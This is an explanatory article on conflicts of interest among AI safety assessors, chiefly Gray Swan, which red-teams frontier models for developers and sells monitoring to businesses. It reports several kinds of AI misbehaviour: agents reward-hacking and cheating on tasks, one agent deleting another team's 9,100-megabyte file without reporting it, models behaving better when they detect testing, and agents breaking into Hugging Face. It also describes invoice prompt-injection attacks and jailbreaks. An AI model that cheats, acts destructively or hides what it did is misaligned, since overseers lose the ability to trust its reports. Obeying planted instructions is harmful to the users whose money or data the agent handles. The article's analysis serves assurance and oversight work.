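# AI safety vendors that sell to the developers they assess: conflicts of interest and disclosure

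## What AI assurance is and what makes an assessor independent

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or a company's claims about it, and reporting the result to people who rely on it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this checking themselves. They also bring in assessors, outside bodies that test a model or examine a developer's practices. The developer often cites their findings in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some assessors also do other business with the developer or its customers, such as fixing the weaknesses they find or selling software that guards the model in use. This raises the question of whether their findings count as independent evidence. Accountants and doctors have argued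 over similar questions for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Six kinds of work on one model

Suppose a bank wants to use a developer's model to read customers' emails and make the payments they ask for. Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and recording what it does. For example, engineers might give it a thousand ordinary emails and check each payment. Red teaming means attacking the model, with permission, to find its failures. A red team might hide white text in an invoice, instructing the model to send the money elsewhere, and vary the wording until it does. Hardening means changing the model or its safeguards so that known attacks stop working. The developer or a contractor might retrain the model on the invoices that caused it to misdirect payments. Runtime monitoring means using software at the bank after launch to check the emails, the model's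 replies and its payments, and to block anything that breaks a policy, such as a large transfer to a new recipient.

An evaluation uses repeated trials to measure how a model behaves. If the model obeys the hidden text in 12 of 500 doctored invoices, the evaluator reports a failure rate of 2.4% and explains how far that figure is likely to hold outside the test. An audit checks whether the developer has met a stated standard, such as a promise never to release a model that obeys hidden instructions more than 1% of the time. The auditor reads the test logs, interviews staff, confirms that the bank received the same model the developer tested, and reports whether the developer kept its promise.

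People in the field use words like "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. In their voluntary pledges of September 2026, several AI companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as though the two were interchangeable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms more strictly. "Assessment" is the broadest and covers any effort to determine the properties of a system or company. "Verification" confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training. The paper reserves "audit" for a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which gives others assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

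Hardening and monitoring may make the bank's customers safer, but neither produces a finding that outsiders can rely on. Red teaming can help fix a system or inform outsiders, depending on whether the results go into a repair list or a published report. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a similar distinction when it sorts outside assessments by function. An assessor may confirm the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them, or probe the model with its own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. It may also lend the developer expertise and extra staff, which the Forum calls "supplementation" and describes as less about evaluating safety claims.

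### Who assesses and who reads the result

Certifiers of ordinary products classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own model. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks it or hires someone to do so. For example, a bank might test an assistant on its own invoices before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither makes nor uses the product. AI companies apply "third party" to almost any outside firm, including one that the developer chose and pays, and even one that supplements the developer's staff, so readers can infer little about independence from the label. Brundage and colleagues do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some separation from the product teams.

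The developer is usually the first to read an assessor's findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, quotes Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute on how results feed a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the company decides on release. Enterprise buyers such as the bank want a finding they can rely on, since few of them could examine a frontier model themselves. Regulators look for evidence that a company follows its rules. The public mostly gets the system card, which NPR reported can include little detail about how evaluators reached a result.

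Some of this unevenness is deliberate. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else, because the details may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. The people least able to check a finding therefore see the least of it and must rely most on the assessor's independence. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

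### Conflict of interest, bias and misconduct

The most widely cited definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug and device companies have long had financial ties to the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The National Academies, in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, define it as circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the role, such as sound research or patients' welfare. For an AI assessor, it is an accurate account of the model's risks. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate in themselves. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* also includes avoiding a loss, which for an assessor might be the loss of access to the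 next model.

Under this definition, a conflict exists as soon as the circumstances do, whether or not they affect anyone's judgement. Finding that an assessor has a conflict is therefore a judgement about its situation, not its character. People often object that critics should look at their work instead of their income. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, that most people who depend on a professional judgement cannot check it, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. They add that many judgements are close calls with plausible reasons on each side, so accepting them depends on trusting whoever made them.

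AI evaluation involves many close judgements. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. A tester has to decide whether an odd answer counts as a failure, and how many more attempts to make before reporting that none succeeded. A secondary interest can influence these decisions, but honest testers can also get them wrong, so a finding that later proves mistaken is weak evidence that a conflict distorted it.

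A strong opinion or a career in the subject does not by itself create a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats training, employment and curiosity about a field as part of being a researcher, and argues that the problem arises when others rely on a person's expert judgement and a competing interest may dominate it. Readers may want to know that an evaluator has long thought AI dangerous, but they can weigh that view without looking for a payment behind it.

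A conflict of interest can lead to bias, misconduct or both, but often leads to neither. Bias is a tendency to judge in one direction, and it can arise without payment. For example, an evaluator shows confirmation bias if they expect a model to pass because its predecessor did, and so skim the strange results. Misconduct is a breach of duty, such as deleting the failed runs before writing the report.

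### Independence and the threats to it

Accountants have defined independence in more detail than AI assessors have. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2023) divides it into two parts. Independence of mind (or independence in fact) means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. An assessor can have either without the other, since a tester who owns shares in the developer may still write a harshly critical report, and one with no ties may be swayed by flattery.

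Readers of a system card can see only whether an assessor appears independent, and sometimes they cannot see even that. The National Academies distrust policies that distinguish "perceived" conflicts of interest from "actual" ones, because the distinction suggests that nothing is wrong until someone puts a secondary interest, such as financial gain, first. Accountants avoid this problem by requiring auditors to appear independent as well as be independent.

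IESBA also sorts the threats to independence into five categories. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Threat | What might go wrong | Example in AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the assessor | An assessor hopes that the developer will renew its testing contract |
| Self-review | The assessor does not properly judge its own earlier work | A company tests a filter that it built for the developer |
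| Advocacy | The assessor promotes the client's position too far to stay objective | An assessor lobbies for a developer's preferred law, then rates the developer's safety practices |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too accepting | Testers examine a model that their friends and former colleagues trained |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the assessor | A developer hints that a harsh report will end early access to its models |

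One circumstance can create several threats. A company that built a filter and hopes to sell the next version faces both self-review and self-interest threats. An accountant who identifies a threat must ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would find its level acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the circumstance causing it, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat, or turn down the work.

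IESBA counts more than 130 jurisdictions that adopt, use or refer to its code. Its *International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance* (IESBA, 2025) applies the same five threats to everyone who checks companies' sustainability reports, whether or not they are accountants. One of its examples of self-review is a practitioner who designs a reporting system and then issues an assurance report on how well it operates. A company that hardens a model's safeguards and then vouches for them is in much the same position.

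AI assessors have no professional code that broad, although several have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions. More than 100 people in the field signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside a developer. Under the letter, a "meaningfully independent" organisation must, at minimum, not be owned or governed by a frontier company, have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and take no reward contingent on its findings. Those conditions cover control and money, while friendship and fear fall under the letter's broader demands that evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts and that companies not interfere.

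The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) seems to meet all of the letter's minimum conditions on ownership, business and pay, but it still has ties to AI companies. NPR quotes its disclosure that working on unreleased models, and using AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Some METR staff and collaborators on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees, and METR shared a research centre with some of them. It otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their staff, and it retains autonomy over its methods. METR itself disclosed these self-interest and familiarity threats, and the record contains no sign that it softened a result.

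### Assessment by consent

Most AI assessors have no legal power to enter a company, see a model or delay its release, unlike bank supervisors, who can demand documents and impose penalties. Saying that assessors "oversee" AI companies is therefore loose. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation of frontier models, and that the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield meaningful results, which leaves developers to decide when an assessment happens and how deep it goes.

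Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of the companies in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same cause. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. IESBA's definition of intimidation includes perceived pressure, so it can apply to an assessor that depends on a developer's invitation even if the developer never makes a threat.

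### Types of assessor

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR he estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so they don't need fees from developers, but they still depend on developers to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' pre-release tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

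Most of the better-known evaluators are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Examples include METR, Transluce and the biology specialist SecureBio. Many depend on grants, so even a nonprofit that takes no payment from developers can come to rely on donors whose wealth grows as the developers prosper. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* is about Redwood Research, which OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood's funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares.

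Large consultancies are newer to this work. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. Accenture already had an arrangement with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Holding both roles appears hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business, regardless of how good Accenture's findings turn out to be.

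For-profit vendors sell assessments. EquiStamp, for example, builds and runs evaluations, and a client asked it for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, according to Axios. These vendors need customers, and there are few frontier developers. The skills used to find a model's weaknesses also help repair them and protect the businesses that deploy the model, so a vendor has a reason to sell all three services.

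## How one company sells to both developers and their customers

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, attacks unreleased models for frontier developers, trains models to resist misuse, and sells monitoring software to other businesses. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, both professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it in 2023, according to a profile in Forbes' Bosnian edition, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. That year they had found that adding a string of random characters to a prompt could get past the safety filters of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. When Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, it offered both tools to assess the risks of AI systems and tools to protect them in use (Gray Swan, 2024). OpenAI became its first customer within a month. Fredrikson is chief executive. Kolter is chief scientist and also sits on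 the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### From a contest to a product

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from Arena, an online contest it has run since September 2024. Arena pays contestants who trick AI models into breaking their rules. The first targets were mostly chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Fredrikson recalled that contestants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took them hours, but they usually succeeded within about a day.

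Most targets are now agents, which browse the web, read files and act for a user. The usual attack on them is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, like the white text in the bank's invoice. Contestants plant these instructions in simulated websites and documents, so a successful attack does no real damage. In one contest, which Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarised in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and each model failed against at least some of them.

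These attacks cost little to collect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that also reports on Arena, counts 8.5 million conversations across 19 challenges and a little over $1 million in prizes. That is about 12 cents a conversation. Forbes describes a security engineer at the games company Blizzard who attempted more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Developers pay part of the prize money. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a contest that opened in October 2026. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted contestants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

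Gray Swan uses the records of these attacks to train Shade, an AI agent that attacks other AI systems. Whenever a customer's engineers change their software, Shade can try many variations of an attack and show them where it is vulnerable. Gray Swan also uses the records to train Cygnal, a runtime monitoring product that enforces policies the customer writes.

Suppose a contestant finds that a model will pay a false invoice if hidden text looks like a note from the accounts department. The developer gets a transcript and retrains the model. The vendor trains Shade to write similar notes and try them on a bank's assistant, and trains Cygnal to recognise and stop them. The vendor is then paid by the developer for finding the weakness and by the bank for protecting against it.

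*Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, an essay by Gray Swan investor Madrona, states that the company's "product and its lab work are the same work". In *Investing in Gray Swan*, Jake Flomenberg of Wing Venture Capital, another investor, similarly credits the company with a "defensible data advantage that compounds over time". Both firms profit if buyers agree. Their reasoning is partly sound, since a monitoring company with no access to unreleased models would have to learn from older attacks. But it doesn't show that Cygnal blocks more attacks than its rivals do, which would require an independent comparison.

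### What each party pays for

| Party | Pays or contributes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Fees for private testing, and some of Arena's prize money | Attacks to fix, comparisons with other models, and findings to cite |
| Arena contestants | Time and ideas for attacks | Prizes, training certificates, and a chance to join private tests |
| Businesses that use AI | Fees for Shade and Cygnal | A list of weaknesses in their own agents, and a monitor that blocks attacks |
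| Software platforms | Access to their customers | Security features to offer those customers |
| Investors | Capital | Shares in the company |

Besides a list of failures, developers can buy scores that compare a model with its earlier versions and with competitors' models, according to Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. The page promises "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card", another name for a system card. It also offers the same stream of attacks to the teams that design a model's safeguards and continue its training after the initial stage. A developer can therefore use one supplier both to improve a model and to provide evidence about it.

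The page also advertises "weight-level safety training" for companies that build open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model without the developer's filters. Gray Swan offers to change the weights so that the model's safety training is harder to remove. One of its methods, called circuit breakers, interrupts a model's internal processing when the model begins to produce harmful output. A company that sells this kind of hardening has a stake in how the model performs on later tests.

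Businesses buy Shade and Cygnal directly or through other software. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud, has built Cygnal into its AI products. It also uses Gray Swan's software to attack two agents it sells, Cortex Code and Snowflake Intelligence. In one test described by Forbes, the software looks for hidden instructions on outside websites that could make an agent email confidential earnings figures to an attacker. Snowflake's investment arm owns shares in Gray Swan, so Snowflake is a customer, a sales channel and a part-owner. Gray Swan has since added its monitoring to Bifrost and TrueFoundry, two gateways through which businesses send requests to AI models.

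### Funding, customers and system cards

In May 2026 Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors led by Wing and Madrona, including Samsung's venture arm and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. The company's own announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), reports more than 20 customers, counting both developers and other businesses. Forbes put the company's value at $200 million and reported that leading AI developers supplied most of its revenue.

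Forbes and Madrona together name seven developers as Gray Swan customers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI and ByteDance. If that list is complete, each supplies on average at least 7% of Gray Swan's revenue. The actual shares are probably uneven, but neither source gives them. Madrona also claims that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing contracts, grew more than tenfold in two quarters. It gives no starting figure, so readers can infer little about the company's size. New sales to businesses would make Gray Swan less dependent on developers, though those sales depend partly on its reputation among developers.

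According to Link, 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan, including cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Forbes and Madrona repeat the number. Madrona adds that Gray Swan was the only outside security partner named in the card for Anthropic's Mythos model. These citations show that developers use Gray Swan's tests and say so publicly, but not how hard the tests were or what the developers changed afterwards.

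Gray Swan uses the citations to sell to other businesses. Its website invites them to buy "the same technology all leading frontier labs rely on". Flomenberg, quoted in the funding announcement, argued that corporate security teams were now applying the developers' standard to their own AI systems. A bank that can't test a frontier model itself might reasonably consider which suppliers the developers chose. But developers choose suppliers for their own purposes, and a company that is good at supplying attacks may not be good at monitoring a bank's AI systems.

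### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly ranks AI models, including those of its own customers. Gray Swan lists 17 benchmarks, which test different models on the same tasks, and has published reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results for free. They keep the test items private so that models can't learn the answers from training data, so outsiders can see a score but can't judge whether each item was fair. The company says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, according to the news site iAfrica.

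Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks. Those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, bias and how people interact with AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The reward-hacking benchmark seems to fall outside that group, since the tracker places it under "loss of control". The tracker's change log lists a credit to Meta, a Gray Swan customer, on this benchmark, with no description of what Meta did.

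Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, running each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

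OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The table gives a selection of the scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
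| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Differences near the top can therefore come from just one or two scenarios. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is too wide to determine its exact rank. The gap between the leaders and the two models above 50% is far too large to come from one or two scenarios.

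Even the low scores may matter in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a cheating rate "very close to 0%", because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

Every developer in the table is a Gray Swan customer. Google DeepMind and xAI ranked at the bottom, so the company probably did not simply favour its customers. It is harder to check whether it favoured one customer over the others, because outsiders cannot rerun the private items. OpenAI's lead could just reflect better training. Customers could also gain an advantage without any favouritism, because Gray Swan takes some of its test attacks from Arena, and developers can buy attacks from Arena to improve their models. That advantage would apply more to the tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection than to those of reward hacking, where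 the agent cheats without an attacker.

The ranking changes for indirect prompt injection. iAfrica reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest rates, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and highest for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%.

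These figures give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works, so they are higher than the success rate for a single attack. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% over 15 attempts would mean about 17% for each one, and 2.3% would mean less than 0.2%. Real attacks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. In a separate Arena contest in November, human contestants broke the same Nvidia model in 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate among 24 models. Gray Swan ran that contest too, but the agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one benchmark caused the low ranking. Any influence Nvidia had as a partner did not keep its model out of last place.

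The tracker also tests whether people can get models to help with chemical and biological weapons. Single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often.

News coverage has treated the tracker as independent evidence. iAfrica called it a "new independent tracker", and Faisal described the cheating score as the "first independent yardstick" for buyers, although he also mentioned that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers. Some readers of the rankings are potential customers. Kolter told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know whether the model behaves reasonably by default. A company that sees the 94.3% and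 still wants to use Nvidia's model has an obvious reason to buy a monitor, and Gray Swan sells one, so the score can help its sales even if it is accurate.

### The Cygnet entry

The day after the launch, Gray Swan added a prompt-injection result for an entry called "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Gray Swan sells hardening for open-weight models and has a product called Cygnet, so the entry is probably a version of Nvidia's model that Gray Swan retrained or fitted with its own safeguards. The note announcing the result includes neither a score nor the name of whoever modified the model.

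If Gray Swan did the hardening, it tested its own work with a benchmark that it wrote and whose items it keeps private, which accountants would call a self-review threat. A large improvement on 94.3% would also advertise the product. The improvement might still be real, and an outside laboratory could check it by attacking both versions with methods that Gray Swan had not used in training.

### Three other vendors

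Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models scheme (covertly pursue their own aims), has moved towards a similar mix of work. It began under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity houses a project and handles its money. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The founder of another safety start-up with that legal form has said that no investor seemed to mind it in an early funding round.

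Apollo offers a product called Watcher and builds tools to observe and control coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. It generally asks clients to pay a market rate, and it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo would spend four months inside the company as one of four outside assessors. Apollo is thus assessing a major maker of coding agents while selling tools to businesses that use such agents.

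Goodfire, another of the four, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire's plan to use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". Debugging and improving a model is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to checking the developer's claims. If Goodfire later reported that the model had become better aligned, it would be judging a result it had helped produce.

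Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in security. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Its reported work is mostly for developers, so it looks less like a dual-business vendor than Gray Swan or Apollo does, although it may depend just as much on developers' fees.

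### The argument for selling safety

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that some products can turn a profit while reducing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the work people do. He names Gray Swan, Goodfire, Irregular and Apollo among the companies working on such products. He discusses whether these products help, but not whether a company that sells them can impartially assess its customers.

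The argument depends on how closely the wishes of paying customers match what would prevent extreme harm. If they match well, a company can learn which safety tools work from complaints and sales faster than from academic research. Otherwise, the company drifts towards whatever sells. Hobbhahn compares safety to solar power, which needed scientific breakthroughs in universities before it needed companies to manufacture at scale. He thinks some areas of AI safety have reached the second stage.

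Hobbhahn expects the first systems able to automate AI research to be larger versions of today's models, trained for longer and on longer tasks. If so, monitoring tools built now would carry over, at least in part. He acknowledges that someone who expects AGI to come from a very different kind of system, or who thinks safety depends mainly on unsolved theory, has little reason to accept this reasoning.

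He also sees an overlap between ordinary business problems and extreme ones. A well-calibrated monitor that a company uses to catch an agent leaking its secrets might be adapted to help a developer detect scheming, and access controls designed for dishonest employees can also limit a misaligned model. Businesses would supply large amounts of data on real failures, which researchers otherwise struggle to get.

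Hobbhahn's other argument is financial. IT security accounts for about 5% to 10% of IT spending, and he thinks AI safety could take a similar share as AI does more of the economy's work. He estimated that a group could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Investors can often provide such sums faster than donors.

Prompt injection fits his argument well. Developers and banks both want to stop it, and the same Arena records help them do so. A bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model would hide its aims from its developer or help someone make a chemical weapon. Developers, governments and donors are the likely buyers of those tests, so growing sales to businesses might do little to improve the tests.

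Several people who commented on a longer version of the essay had doubts. One, who was considering building safety monitors himself, worried that they would mostly make AI more reliable for commercial use, and that a developer with no interest in safety might build the same thing. Businesses that trusted their agents more would buy more AI, which would make frontier models more profitable. Someone who builds monitors replied that this was plausible, but that the effect would be small compared with the work of the hundreds of people at AI companies who advance the models full-time. That reply addresses how capable models become, but it is less convincing about profits, since a product that removes businesses' main worry about agents could raise demand for them considerably.

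The same commenter saw promise in using monitors to collect examples of misbehaviour in real work, but pointed out that the examples might contain a customer's private code. A company might then learn a lot that it could not share with other researchers.

Another commenter thought Hobbhahn worried too much about finding a product that was both safe and profitable from the start. In the commenter's view, successful start-ups often change direction, so founders could build whatever customers wanted and return to the harder safety problems later with more money and staff. Hobbhahn warns that companies can get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit. By the time a company could afford to return to those problems, its investors and customers would have their own views on how to spend the money.

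## How the two sources of income can bend a finding

A dual-business vendor's two kinds of customer give it conflicting incentives when it reports a test result. A developer about to launch a model would like to report that it withstood attack, so the developer's fees give the vendor a reason for leniency, which here means making a model look safer than the evidence warrants. The vendor also has a reason for alarm, or making the model look more dangerous than the evidence warrants, because a bank is more likely to pay for runtime monitoring if the model failed.

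Either source of income could distort a finding without the vendor inventing a result, because someone has to choose the test's scope (the settings and hazards to cover), the attacks to try, the threshold for failure, and the report's wording and timing. Scope alone can change how safe a system appears. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, one of Gray Swan's founders cautioned that some very low attack rates came from a specific coding environment. He expected the rates to be "a lot higher" for agents that operate a whole computer. A report that gave only the coding figure would be accurate but would mislead a bank whose agent clicks through web pages.

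### Renewing the developer's contract

A vendor that keeps a developer happy may gain another contract and early access to the next model. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that many assessors are small and can come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company. They think this can weaken scrutiny even without fraud. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman is concerned with access as well as money. He imagines an evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing, and argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot remove that fear.

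The pressure is probably weak in private tests. Developers hire red teams to find faults before attackers do, so a long list of failures can help a vendor win the next contract. Developers' interests are more mixed when they want to quote the result. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it wants outside assessments to protect it against blind spots and to build trust in its safeguards. Finding blind spots takes harsh testing, but favorable results build trust more easily.

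Gray Swan's sales page is aimed at developers whose safety claims must "survive public scrutiny". The company offers them transcripts, raw data and judgements of how severe each failure is. A vendor could easily be lenient about severity. If a model gives an attacker half of a workable plan, one tester might call that a serious failure and another a minor one. A reader of the system card might see only the number of serious failures.

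Developers also influence what vendors test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for one developer. Gray Swan covered prompt injection and jailbreaks related to biological weapons, while METR looked at sabotage and Apollo at deception. The developer could review and redact the testers' reports before publication, and it wrote its own summary of their main findings. Gray Swan's founders told Latent Space that many Arena challenges likewise start from what the sponsoring developers need. A vendor can therefore produce a reassuring result without softening it, because the client chose what to test.

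Corrections to a test can favour a client too. According to *Gray Swan*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic together found and fixed grading errors in a benchmark with 19 prompt-injection scenarios. Anthropic's model had the lowest attack success rate on it, and the published scores use the new grading. Leaving known errors in place would have been worse, but a developer has more reason to look for attacks that a grader wrongly counted as successful than for successful attacks it missed. Errors that hurt the client may therefore get fixed more often than errors that help it. If Gray Swan published every model's score under both gradings, readers could see which models the correction helped.

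Two customers' models had the worst cheating scores on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, so the tracker gives little support to the simplest version of this worry, that Gray Swan flatters its customers. But Gray Swan says it funds the tracker itself, so the rankings cannot show how it words the reports developers buy or how it grades severity in them.

### Testing one's own repair

A vendor that hardens a model and then tests it benefits from a good score, which justifies its fee and helps it sell the same treatment to other developers. This interest is most likely to affect which attacks the vendor tries. In a hypothetical case, a vendor retrains a model on 1,000 prompt injections and tests it with 1,000 more written by the same people. The attack success rate falls from 30% to 1%. Another team with different methods might still succeed 20% of the time, because the model has learned to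 recognise one group's habits. The vendor could report the 1% in good faith, even though its choice of test made the improvement look larger.

Hardening can also make a model worse at ordinary work. Gray Swan advertises a "near-zero capability penalty" for its weight-level training, but the measured penalty depends on which abilities the company chose to test. Link claims that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than "other solutions", but does not name the rival products or the test.

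The tracker lists Cygnet, which is apparently Gray Swan's own hardened version of an Nvidia model. The same benchmark's attacks broke the original model 94.3% of the time, so at least some of them are effective, and Cygnet's entry is not evidence that Gray Swan chose easy attacks.

### The GPT-5.5 release

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much it can matter who tests a repair. The UK's AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cybersecurity tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model with similar abilities, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from unvetted users.

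The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports in the system card that it then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

OpenAI relied on external red-teaming campaigns for evidence about the final version. It reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak that these campaigns had found. This result is useful because a repair must at least stop known attacks, but it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody had yet tried. It also excludes jailbreaks that testers could not reproduce or that they rated as moderate.

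In its account of the campaigns, OpenAI does not name the red-teamers, say how many attempts they made or explain who verified the results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the red-teamers also sold hardening or monitoring, or hoped for more work from OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have used the campaigns to check successive versions of the safeguards, and it then cited the campaigns as evidence that the last version worked. Red-teamers who had helped improve the safeguards over several rounds would have been partly reviewing their own work.

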